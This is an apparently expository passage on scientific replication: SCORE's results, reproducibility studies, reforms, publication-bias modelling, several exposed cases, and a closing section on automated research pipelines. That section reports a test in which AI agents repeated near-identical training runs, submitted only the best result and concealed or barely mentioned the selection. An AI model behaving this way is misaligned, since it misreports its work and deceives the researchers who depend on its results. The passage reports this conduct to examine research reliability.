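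The papers were selected at random, but organisers then had to find a team with the right skills, equipment and time for each one, and for most they found none. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, which came from 54 journals and contained 274 of the claims to be tested. Psychology supplied 24 per cent of the original 3,900 papers but 35 per cent of the finished replications. Expensive and slow studies are probably under-represented, and nobody knows whether they are more or less reliable than cheap, quick ones.

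Each team wrote a plan, using the original materials where it could get them. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including at least one original author if any were willing. The team then registered the approved plan publicly before starting. These steps made it harder for original authors to find fault with the procedure only after seeing the result, and for replicators to adjust their analysis until the effect disappeared. The teams collected new data for 98 papers. For the other 66, they used existing data that the original study had not used, such as a different survey. The success rates were similar, at 48 and 51 per cent respectively.

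Most of the replications were large, and their median power to detect an effect of the original size was 99.6 per cent. If the original studies had measured their effects accurately, nearly all the replications should have succeeded.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1 per cent) gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. Some papers contributed several claims, which may succeed or fail together, so Tyner and colleagues also counted each paper once, with each claim in a paper of four weighted as a quarter. On that count, 49.3 per cent of papers replicated, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points either way.

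For about 16 of the 164 papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If none of the papers had described a real effect, chance would have produced only about four such reversals. So some of the 16 are probably due to real differences between the original study and the replication, in the people, the measurements or the analysis.

Replication rates by field ranged from 42.5 per cent in economics to 63.1 per cent in education, but with only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers, differences this large could easily arise by chance. Psychology has had the worst publicity, but its rate of 49 per cent looks similar to those of the other fields.

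### Why the definition of success matters

Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other definitions of success to the same replications. The share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent, depending on the definition.

An invented pair of studies with typical numbers shows how this can happen. The median original study had 206 participants and found a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median replication had 545 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. Suppose one original study and its replication had these numbers. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and from 0.02 to 0.18 for the replication. The table applies five of the thirteen definitions to this pair and gives the share of SCORE papers that met each one.

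| Definition of success | Does the invented pair succeed? | SCORE papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The original effect lies inside the replication's interval | No | 28.6% |
| The replication's effect lies inside the original's interval | No | 38.6% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Yes | 49.3% |
| The replication's effect lies inside a wider interval that allows for error in both studies (0.09 to 0.39) | Yes | 51.2% |
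| The two studies pooled together give a significant effect | Yes | 74.8% |

The definitions give different results because they test different things. This replication is good evidence that an effect exists and that it is smaller than 0.25. A government deciding whether to spend money on the finding would care about the size, while a psychologist testing a theory might care only that the effect exists.

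The pooled figure is the least useful of the five because the original result counts towards its own confirmation. If the replication in the example had found a correlation of only 0.01, the pooled result would still have been significant. Tyner and colleagues suggest using this method only when it is safe to assume that the original result wasn't selected for being positive, but they selected every original result here for that reason.

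The fall in effect size does not depend on the cutoff for counting a replication as successful. A correlation of 0.25 means that one measurement accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other, while a correlation of 0.10 means it accounts for only 1 per cent. The replication found a smaller effect than the original in 80 per cent of the papers where the team could compare the two.

### Earlier projects

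Smaller projects had led people to expect similar results. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. The replicators judged 39 per cent of the replications successful, and 47 per cent of the original effects lay inside the replication's confidence interval. The replicated effects were about half the size of the originals.

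Laboratory biology proved harder to check. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, describe a plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. The data needed to calculate the original effect sizes were public for only four of the experiments. In the end they repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers, and according to The New York Times, fewer than half of the results held up.

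### Same data, same answer?

Reproduction should be much easier than replication, because it needs no new data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, set out to reproduce 600 of SCORE's papers. They couldn't attempt most of them, because researchers had made their data available for only 144 papers, or 24 per cent. The share was a little over half in political science and about 3 per cent in education. The team could rebuild the datasets for another 38 papers from underlying sources, such as public records.

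The team assessed 143 of the 600 papers. It reproduced the published numbers exactly for 53.6 per cent of those and at least roughly (within 15 per cent of the original effect or within .05 of the original p-value) for 73.5 per cent. The team could therefore confirm the exact published numbers for about 77 of the 600 papers.

When Miske and colleagues had both a paper's data and its computer code, they got exactly the same numbers for about 75 per cent of papers and at least roughly the same for 88 per cent. When they had to rebuild the dataset and write their own code, those figures fell to 11 and 38 per cent. A written description of an analysis often leaves out small decisions, such as how to treat missing answers, and someone who has to guess them will get slightly different results, so a mismatch does not mean that the original paper was wrong.

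In the robustness study, Balazs Aczel and colleagues gave the original data from each of 100 papers to at least five analysts, who each decided independently how to test one claim. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, rising to 57 per cent when the team allowed four times as much difference. In 74 per cent of reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original paper, in 24 per cent found no effect or could not tell, and in 2 per cent found the opposite effect. The 2 per cent is a share of reanalyses, not papers, and an opposite result may reflect an odd choice by only one of the analysts who tested that claim.

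### A more encouraging study

A separate project in the same issue of *Nature* had better results. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 papers from 2022 and 2023. Much of the work began at "replication games", one-day events where small teams of researchers check a recent paper in their own field. The teams reproduced more than 85 per cent of the published claims. When they reanalysed the data in other reasonable ways, 72 per cent of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99 per cent of its original size.

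Abel Brodeur told Science Friday that the results were better mainly because the papers were newer and their authors more willing to share data. He recalled that when he was a student in 2010, his own coding "was terrible" and there was hardly any code online to learn from. For reproduction, the comparison with SCORE supports his explanation. All twelve journals his group studied require authors to share data and code, and its reproduction rate of 85 per cent is close to SCORE's 88 per cent for papers where both were available.

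There is little sign that conclusions in the newer papers are less sensitive to the analyst's choices. Their robustness figure of 72 per cent is no better than SCORE's 74, although the two measure slightly different things. Results were most fragile when the teams changed how they measured the outcome, with only 45 per cent of significant estimates holding up. Brodeur and colleagues also found that published test results cluster just past the threshold for significance, a well-known sign that authors or journals have favoured significant results. The reanalyses show no such clustering.

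The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Some papers had many duplicate observations or mislabeled who had received a treatment. Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty numbers, so a paper can be reproducible and still contain such mistakes. To find them, someone has to read the code or rewrite it, and journal reviewers rarely see the code.

When teams added new data, such as a more recent round of a survey, 87 per cent of significant estimates held up. This figure is not directly comparable with SCORE's 49 per cent. SCORE excluded 27 replications that mixed new data with old from its main results because they were not independent of the original studies.

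Brodeur and colleagues call their sample "highly selective" and say that their reproduction rate may be an upper limit. More experienced teams also found fewer results robust, so the 72 per cent would probably have been lower if every team had been as experienced as those. Teams chose most of the papers themselves, and the results would understate how many findings hold up if teams had looked for weak papers, but fewer than 4 per cent gave that as their reason.

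### What a failed replication does not show

SCORE's 49 per cent is a replication rate, not the share of published findings that are true. A replication can fail even when the effect is real, and the most predictable reason is regression to the mean. A result picked because it was high will usually be lower the next time, since luck probably helped it the first time.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and many teams each study 206 people. With that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. About 30 per cent of the teams will find one that large, all of them overestimating the effect, and their average result will be about 0.18. If journals publish only those studies, the published effect will be nearly twice the true one even though nobody has done anything wrong. Tyner and colleagues expected some overestimation of this kind because they replicated only positive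 results. They also counted all the results in 200 of the papers and found that about 90 per cent were significant, so they had few negative findings to choose from.

The replications had a median power of 99.6 per cent to detect effects as large as the original ones, but less power to detect smaller effects. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people will detect it only about 65 per cent of the time. To produce SCORE's success rate, about 48 per cent of the papers would have to be right if all the real effects were as large as first reported, and about 75 per cent if the effects were mostly around 0.10. These are rough figures, and "right" here means only that there is some effect in the claimed direction, even if it is much smaller than the paper reported.

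A replication can also fail because conditions have changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour in which Americans responded to Barack Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Which of these is a fair test depends on what the original claim was about.

Replicators make mistakes too. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes the cancer project's unfinished replications of 11 papers. Four produced no results and the rest were only partly completed, often because of ordinary technical problems. The problems were obvious in these cases, but a similar problem in a completed experiment might have looked like evidence against the original claim.

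Original authors can use any of these explanations to dismiss a failed replication, but each is more believable for one study than for 80. SCORE's teams had large samples, often had the original materials, and invited the original authors to comment on the plans. Bad luck and clumsy replicators probably don't account for most of the failures, though they may well account for some. Tyner and colleagues conclude that the problem to solve is "overconfidence" in published results. Brodeur disbelieves a new finding until other researchers have found something similar three, four or five times.

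### Do reforms help?

Many journals now require authors to share data and code, and there is fairly good evidence that sharing has increased. In the journals that Brodeur and colleagues studied, the proportion of papers with data and code files rose from 59 per cent in 2014 to about 90 per cent in 2021–2023. In journals that appointed an editor to check the files, much of the rise came within a year.

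In *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders writes that the SCORE team exactly reproduced 70.5 per cent of papers from journals with sharing or checking policies, against 40.7 per cent from journals without them. The policies may not explain the whole difference, because they are concentrated in economics and political science, where analyses may be easier to rerun anyway. Saunders also notes that economics did very well on reproduction and worst on replication. Its last place may be chance, given so few papers, but there is no sign that findings replicate more often in fields with better sharing.

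Preregistration is a more direct check on false positives. Before collecting data, researchers publicly post a dated plan that states their hypothesis, how many people they will test and how they will analyse the results. If Dana Carney's team had done this for power posing, readers could have seen that the team kept adding participants and checking the result. But a plan can be too vague to rule anything out, readers may never compare it with the paper, and researchers can still leave a disappointing study unpublished.

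Registered reports also deal with the problem of unpublished studies. Researchers send a journal their plan before they have any data, and reviewers criticise it while there is still time to change the experiment. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the results however they turn out. *The challenges of replication* (2017) explains that the cancer project worked this way, publishing its reviewed plans before collecting data.

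Both practices seem to get more negative results published. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. In psychology, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in 2021 that 96 per cent of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports.

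Both comparisons were observational. Treatments for heart disease had improved by 2000, which made it harder for new ones to show a benefit, and many of the registered reports were replications of results that people may already have doubted. The gap between 96 and 44 per cent is still too large to dismiss. Psychologists are unlikely to predict their results correctly 96 per cent of the time, especially with small samples.

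To show that reforms make positive results more reliable, and don't just produce more negative ones, researchers have to make new discoveries under the stricter rules and then try to repeat them. John Protzko, Jon Krosnick and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, one of the leaders of SCORE, reported doing this in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. Four laboratories took 16 new findings and repeated each other's experiments, with large samples, preregistration and full sharing of methods. They reported that 86 per cent of the replications succeeded and credited the stricter practices for the result.

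Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, went through the project's public files. The paper described its analyses as preregistered, but the critics found no preregistered plan for the main claim about high replicability. The project had originally set out to study why effects seem to shrink when scientists repeat them. The critics also objected that no group of laboratories had worked without the stricter practices, so there was nothing to compare the 86 per cent with. The laboratories had chosen their 16 findings after pilot studies, so they might have picked effects that were easy to repeat.

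The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors cited the false statement about preregistration and said that the authors had chosen measures and analyses after seeing the data. The authors accepted that the statement was wrong but disputed other criticisms. The individual experiments may be sound, and nobody showed that the 16 effects were false, but the paper cannot support its claim about why they replicated. Another round of replications would not have revealed this, because the critics objected to the inference and to the authors' account of their plans. They could make that objection only because the project had kept its plans public.

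SCORE cannot show whether the reforms improved replication, because its papers date from 2009 to 2018 and most of the reforms came late in that period or after it. Replication rates showed no clear change from year to year. Repeating the project with papers from the 2020s would be a better test, particularly if it compared preregistered studies with non-preregistered studies on similar questions.

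Money and careers may matter more than either practice. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, plans to pay for replications of important ideas and start a journal to publish them. Jeremy Berg, who used to run one of its institutes, told The New York Times the plans were "painfully naïve". He doubts that universities will value replications in hiring and promotion just because there are more places to publish them.

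## What happens when the checks are blocked, skipped or hidden?

Critics and replicators need something to examine and the freedom to report what they find. The Soviet state took away that freedom in order to protect one agronomist's biological theories. The blood-testing company Theranos kept its methods secret, and the data company Surgisphere withheld its data. An MIT student's paper reached newspapers and policymakers before it had passed peer review. The chemists who announced cold fusion in 1989 also went to the press first, but other laboratories could try their experiment, and most physicists stopped believing them within weeks.

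### Lysenko and the ban on genetics

Trofim Lysenko, a Ukrainian agronomist, became known in the late 1920s for vernalisation, which meant moistening and chilling winter wheat seed so that farmers could sow it in spring. They normally sow it in autumn because it needs a period of cold before it will flower. Plant scientists already knew that cold brings on flowering, but Lysenko also promised much larger harvests. He later claimed that plants could inherit such changes and that genes did not exist. His evidence on harvests came largely from questionnaires filled in by collective farms, which often had no proper comparison plot.

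The Soviet plant breeder Pyotr Konstantinov tested the promise by comparing treated and untreated wheat at dozens of sites over several years. In 1936 he and two colleagues reported almost no average gain. In reply, Lysenko warned that science would sweep away such data and the people who clung to them.

Soviet biologists had reason to fear opposing Trofim Lysenko. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had at first encouraged Lysenko and later opposed him. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Officials then closed genetics laboratories and withdrew textbooks. A common estimate is that about 3,000 biologists lost their posts.

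Lysenko's ideas spread because newspapers praised him as a practical man of peasant origin and the state ordered farms to use his methods. Physicists helped end his power. They could speak more freely because the government needed them for nuclear weapons, and some sheltered geneticists in their institutes. Nikita Khrushchev, who had protected Lysenko, fell from power in October 1964. In 1965, 29 years after Konstantinov's report, a commission from the Academy of Sciences inspected Lysenko's experimental farm and found that its records did not support his claims about breeding cows for richer milk.

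Soviet genetics had been among the best in the world, and it lost a generation of researchers. Lysenko also held that plants of the same species do not compete, so foresters sowed tree seeds in dense clusters across the steppe, and many of the trees died. Forced collectivisation and grain seizures caused the famine of 1932–33, though popular writers often blame Lysenko, who had little power at the time.

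Konstantinov had tried to replicate Lysenko's work and failed, but there was no way to make Lysenko respond. One of Longino's conditions for useful criticism is that scientists respond to it.

### Theranos and secret methods

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. She claimed that its machines could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and the company began selling tests in pharmacies in 2013. It did not let independent laboratories compare its machines with ordinary ones.

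In early 2015, Ioannidis pointed out in *Stealth research* that Theranos had appeared in The Wall Street Journal, Fortune and Forbes but not in the peer-reviewed medical literature. A database search on 5 January had found only two articles by its employees, neither about its tests. He wrote that stealth research "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted" (quoted in BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos’s Approach to Science*). He told The Stanford Daily that the company's lawyers had tried to persuade him to recant or soften his criticism, but he declined.

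A few months later Eleftherios Diamandis, who ran clinical biochemistry at a Toronto hospital, questioned whether the tests were really faster, cheaper or less painful than ordinary ones. Dark Daily (2015) reported that Mario Plebani, who ran a hospital laboratory in Padua, repeated Diamandis's complaint that nobody had evaluated the system independently. These critics could say only that nobody outside the company could tell whether the machines gave wrong results, and investors could dismiss that as the ordinary secrecy of a company with valuable technology.

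The Wall Street Journal broke the secrecy in October 2015, about eight months after Ioannidis's article. Former employees told its reporter that the company ran most of its tests on conventional machines and that some staff doubted its own devices. Federal inspectors then found serious faults in its laboratory, and in 2016 Theranos cancelled two years of results from its devices. Doctors and patients had already acted on some of those results. According to HealthExec, the company had raised more than $700 million and been valued at $9 billion before it dissolved in 2018. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

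Ioannidis and colleagues later looked at other start-ups worth over a billion dollars. MedCity News (2019) reports that only 34 of the 425 papers these companies had published were highly cited. A publication record is a weak measure of whether a product works, since a company can build a good device and publish nothing. A regulator or an independent laboratory could also test a blood analyser without waiting for a journal article, if the company supplied the device.

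### Surgisphere and withheld data

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 patients in hospital with covid-19. It reported that those who had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, two malaria drugs, died more often and had more heart-rhythm problems. The records came from Surgisphere, an American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors.

The question was urgent and the sample was very large, so doctors and governments acted at once. The World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial. Several other large trials stopped immediately, according to CRSToday Europe.

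Critics could not see the patient records, but they could compare the paper's totals with public figures. The paper listed more covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. Surgisphere said it had assigned an Asian hospital to Australia by mistake. BOOM reports that more than 120 researchers from 24 countries complained in an open letter to the journal that, among other things, the paper did not name the countries that supplied the data.

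The other three authors then asked independent reviewers to examine the database and repeat the analysis. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) reports that Surgisphere would not hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or its audit report, and said that its client agreements forbade it. The three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication. A second paper based on Surgisphere's data, about blood-pressure drugs, had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May, and its authors retracted it on 4 June too.

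Nine days after suspending its trial, the World Health Organization announced that it would resume it, according to the South China Morning Post. The direct harm was therefore a short delay to research that could test whether hydroxychloroquine worked. On 5 June, researchers running a large British randomised trial announced that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The *Lancet* paper had been right that the drug did not help, but its finding was unreliable because nobody could check the data.

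Surgisphere, like Theranos, refused to show its evidence, but critics exposed it far more quickly. One reason is that the paper contained specific numbers that outsiders could check against public records, while Theranos had published almost nothing they could check. Another is that thousands of specialists were reading about covid-19 treatments that month, whereas an equally doubtful paper on a minor disease might still be in the literature.

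### A preprint about AI and materials

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. He wrote that an unnamed American company with more than 1,000 researchers had introduced an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists given the tool had supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovations, as The Decoder recounts.

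Few studies had measured how AI affected real laboratories, so the paper spread quickly. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. The Economist and The Wall Street Journal covered it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

Readers could check the reasoning and the statistics, but not whether the data were genuine. Acemoglu and Autor took their doubts about the research to MIT, which began an internal review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said the author was no longer at the university. The preprint server arXiv later removed the paper.

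It had taken six months. Toner-Rodgers had already submitted the paper to a leading economics journal, but peer review might not have been quicker, because referees usually assume that the data are real. Someone needed to check them by contacting the company or seeing the original records. The harm is hard to estimate, since nobody knows which forecasts and policy papers relied on the figures. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was influencing discussion of AI and science even without formal publication.

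MIT restored the check only in part. It kept the outcome of its review confidential, citing student privacy and its own policy. Outsiders know that MIT distrusts the data but not what its reviewers found, so they have to trust the university as they earlier trusted the author.

### Cold fusion, where outsiders could try

Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced cold fusion at a press conference in Utah on 23 March 1989, before their paper was published. Their cell passed a current between a palladium electrode and another metal electrode in heavy water, which is made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. They claimed that the cell gave off more heat than chemistry could explain and that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the palladium.

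They gave few details, and when the paper came out in April it lacked important controls. But the materials were fairly easy to buy, and laboratories around the world built cells from news reports and faxed copies of the manuscript. Some of the first results were positive. Researchers at Georgia Tech announced that they had detected neutrons, but withdrew the claim within days because they found that their detector responded to heat. A group at Texas A&M reported excess heat and later traced much of it to faulty wiring of a temperature sensor.

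On 1 May, 39 days after the press conference, chemists and physicists from the California Institute of Technology told a meeting of the American Physical Society that they had found neither unexplained heat nor neutrons. They also suggested that poor stirring could make a cell seem to produce extra heat. By then, most physicists were unconvinced. The government panel that Norton discusses reported in November. Utah had meanwhile committed $5 million to cold fusion, and the institute the state funded closed in 1991.

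Fleischmann, Pons and a small group of supporters were not persuaded. They could blame a failure on the wrong kind of palladium or too short a wait, which is the experimenter's regress again, and some proposed a kind of fusion that released hardly any neutrons. They were free to continue their work but could not prevent others from publishing failures. A project funded by Google tried to reproduce the effect and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of it.

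Skipping peer review for the 1989 cold fusion claim wasted several weeks of work in many laboratories, far less than the three decades Soviet biology lost under Lysenko. Attempts to repeat the results failed in both cases, but only the cold fusion failures became widely known at the time.

### When failed repeats go unpublished

If the laboratories that found nothing in 1989 had not reported their results, readers would have heard mainly from the ones with faulty equipment. In most fields, such results routinely go unreported without anyone ordering it, because researchers do not write them up or journals reject them. A literature has publication bias when a study's chance of being published depends on its result.

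Clinical trials offer a rare chance to measure this, because researchers have to register them with regulators. A 2008 study traced antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, three were published as negative, five were published as if they were positive, and 16 were not published at all. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have found 42 apparently positive trials and three negative ones.

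A false finding does harm mainly when textbooks repeat it and other researchers build on it. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* gives the example of the belief that stress causes ulcers, which Marshall and Warren had to overcome when they argued that a bacterium was the cause. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model of how false findings can become accepted as fact even when every study is honest.

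In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction, r, of the negative ones. Readers adjust their belief after each published result as if no results were missing. Once belief rises above an upper limit, scientists treat the claim as a fact and stop testing it. If belief falls below a lower limit, they drop the claim.

If a study has 80 per cent power and a significance threshold, α, of 5 per cent, a positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16 and a negative one multiplies them by about 0.21, so it takes nearly two negative results to cancel a positive one. Readers who start at even odds are 94 per cent confident in the claim after one positive result, and 77 per cent confident if a negative result follows.

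Now suppose the claim is false. Out of every 1,000 tests, about 50 will be positive by chance and 950 negative. The share of published tests that are positive is

α / (α + (1 − α) × r)

If journals publish every result, only 5 per cent of the published results on a false claim are positive, and readers soon stop believing it. If journals publish one negative result in ten, readers see 95 negative results for every 50 positive ones, which is barely enough to lower their belief. At one in twenty, they see slightly more positive results than negative ones, and the average new paper makes the false claim look more likely. Belief stays level, on average, when journals publish a little over 9 per cent of negative results.

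The table gives the model's approximate results for this false claim. Readers accept the claim when they are 99.9 per cent sure it is true and drop it when they are 99.9 per cent sure it is false.

| Negative results that journals publish | Published tests that are positive | Chance that readers accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | under 0.1% |
| One in five | 21% | 6% |
| One in ten | 34% | about 40% |
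| One in twenty | 51% | about 90% |

Demanding more evidence does not help below the break-even point, because each extra paper tends to move readers further towards the wrong conclusion. P-hacking makes the problem worse. If the actual false positive rate is 25 per cent but readers assume it is 5, they will accept a false claim roughly one time in eight, even if journals publish everything. True claims are fairly unlikely to be rejected in any of these cases, because publication bias favours them.

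In the antidepressant trials, negative results were published as negative at about 13 per cent of the rate for positive ones. This is just above the break-even point in the example, but the example assumes good studies. Nissen and colleagues calculate that if studies have 60 per cent power, journals would have to publish negative results at 20 per cent or more of the rate for positive ones to make a false claim unlikely to be accepted as true.

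Real scientists have some protections that the model's readers lack. They may suspect that failures are missing and discount what they read, or lose interest in a claim before it is accepted as fact. Negative results also become more newsworthy once people believe a claim. For example, the first papers on the theory that animals prefer symmetrical mates all reported strong effects, and failures appeared only later. When Nissen and colleagues let the chance of publishing a negative result rise with belief, the model's readers accepted far fewer false claims. A false claim accepted as fact may also conflict with other facts, giving someone a reason to re-examine it. The model covers small claims that scientists settle after one or two dozen studies. Nissen and colleagues warn against applying it to climate change or vaccine safety, where the evidence is vast and well-funded opponents have searched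 it for faults.

McElreath and Smaldino concluded from their model that holding back some results can be useful. Nissen and colleagues object that readers in that model look only at the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. A claim with one negative result therefore gets the same score as a claim with three positive and four negative results. If false positives are rare and studies often miss real effects, the mixed record is strong evidence for the claim, while the single negative result is mild evidence against it. Their objection seems right, although publishing every result would still mean more papers to write and read.

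A high replication rate would not prove that publication bias had gone. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) explains that stricter thresholds for publication would raise the rate automatically, because they favour studies with high power. Journals would leave more results unpublished, yet the published ones would look more reliable.

### Do unreliable papers get cited more?

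Even a published replication failure has no effect if nobody notices it. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations each than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not change noticeably after the failures became public, and only 12 per cent of the later citations examined mentioned the failure.

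Experts betting on the replications had predicted fairly well which papers would fail, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that referees and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They acknowledge that they cannot test this explanation with their data.

Other researchers have not found the same gap. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, examined 99 papers from the psychology project and found practically no difference in citations, but with so few papers he could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, looked at 190 replication attempts, 80 of them successful, and found that citation counts did not predict which findings held up. In the 80 papers where the gap did appear, it was largest among those from *Nature* and *Science*, of which there were only 21.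 It is safer to conclude that citations are a poor sign of reliability than that unreliable work attracts more of them.

Researchers disagree less about what happens after a replication fails. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent compared with a successful one, too little to distinguish from no change. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited the original also cited the replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate with the number expected without the failure. The papers averaged 21 citations a year instead of 24, a drop of 14 per cent, and the drop grew with time.

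These estimates are compatible, since the smaller study could easily have missed a modest decline. Clark and colleagues also note that other criticism of the same papers may have caused part of the drop. Either way, most authors keep citing a finding much as they did before it failed to replicate. They need not stop after one failure, but they should mention it, and few do.

### The failures nobody has caught

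We know about the Lysenko, Theranos, Surgisphere and Toner-Rodgers cases because someone eventually exposed them. They are a biased sample, probably skewed towards claims that were famous enough to attract investigators or specific enough to contradict something on record. We cannot use them to estimate how long an error usually lasts, because they leave out errors that are still accepted, possibly including the longest-lasting ones.

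There is some evidence that many published errors go uncorrected. Psychology journals publish about one correction for every 100 articles, according to *Correction notices in psychology*. Yet when researchers tried to reproduce the numbers in 35 *Cognition* articles with open data, they could not reproduce at least one value in 24 of them, and in 13 they still could not after the original authors helped. Scientists also keep doubts about their own work to themselves. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collects statements from 13 psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their published findings, as Dana Carney had with power posing. A survey for the same project suggested that many other researchers had also lost confidence in a finding they had published but had rarely said so in public.

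The selection also works in the other direction. A company that keeps its methods secret but sells a blood test that works doesn't become a cautionary tale, and Guericke's pump didn't become one either. As with N-rays and power posing, the famous cases can't be used to estimate what share of claims are wrong.

SCORE used random sampling to avoid this problem, but it covered only published papers. Nobody can draw a random sample of unpublished failures or of methods that companies keep secret.

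## How do the results of automated research hold up when others check them?

Automated research should be easier to check than most research by people, because software can record every run it makes, while human scientists rarely publish their failures. An automated research pipeline is software that carries a study from hypothesis to written result with little human work. Most current pipelines use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and code. Developers set these models up as "agents", which choose and carry out their own next steps.

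Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the developers of 24 systems had released. About 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the logs or random-number settings needed to repeat a particular run.

### Where a human group would meet a check

A student usually has to persuade a supervisor, and often a funder, before spending a year on an idea. An automated pipeline can test one straight away, and language models are good at producing ideas that sound attractive. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests of models from 2024 and 2025, where judges rated a model's research ideas more novel than researchers' ideas but less feasible. The advantage disappeared when experts carried out the ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that models also lack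 knowledge of what has failed, because their training texts rarely record it. A model may therefore propose an experiment that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned without reporting it.

Colleagues in a human research group see some of the failed runs, but in an automated pipeline there may be nobody to notice them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after removing the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

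In automated research, one model often chooses which data to use, how to analyse them and when to stop, choices that a co-author or statistician might have questioned. Dana Carney's team checked its power posing result a handful of times during the study, whereas an automated pipeline can try hundreds of analyses overnight. If a critic then reviews the draft, that critic is often another copy of the same model.

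When writing a paper, the model has to match each number to the run that produced it, sometimes among thousands of files. Human authors get this wrong too, but they usually remember doing the experiment. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that an early error can grow as it passes from idea to experiment to manuscript, because each stage builds on the last.

### Many cheap tests of unlikely ideas

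An early pipeline called The AI Scientist produced papers for about $15 each, according to Kong and colleagues. At that price, it makes sense to test ideas that no human group would spend a year on, but most of those ideas will be wrong.

Suppose a pipeline tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which one in 100 is true, with 80 per cent power and the usual 5 per cent threshold. Only about 14 per cent of its positive results are true, compared with 64 per cent in the earlier example, where one in ten hypotheses was true. The table shows how the outcome changes if the pipeline tests the same hypotheses in other ways.

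| How the pipeline tests each hypothesis | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, 5% threshold | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Ten times, reporting only the best result | 100 | about 3,970 | 2% |
| Once, then an independent repeat of each positive | 64 | about 25 | 72% |
| Once, 0.1% threshold, same power | 80 | about 10 | 89% |

The second row assumes that the ten attempts are independent. Ten analyses of the same data are usually similar, so the real figure would be between 2 and 14 per cent. The last row requires a little over twice as much data for each test. A simulation may easily produce that much, but a hospital may be unable to collect it.

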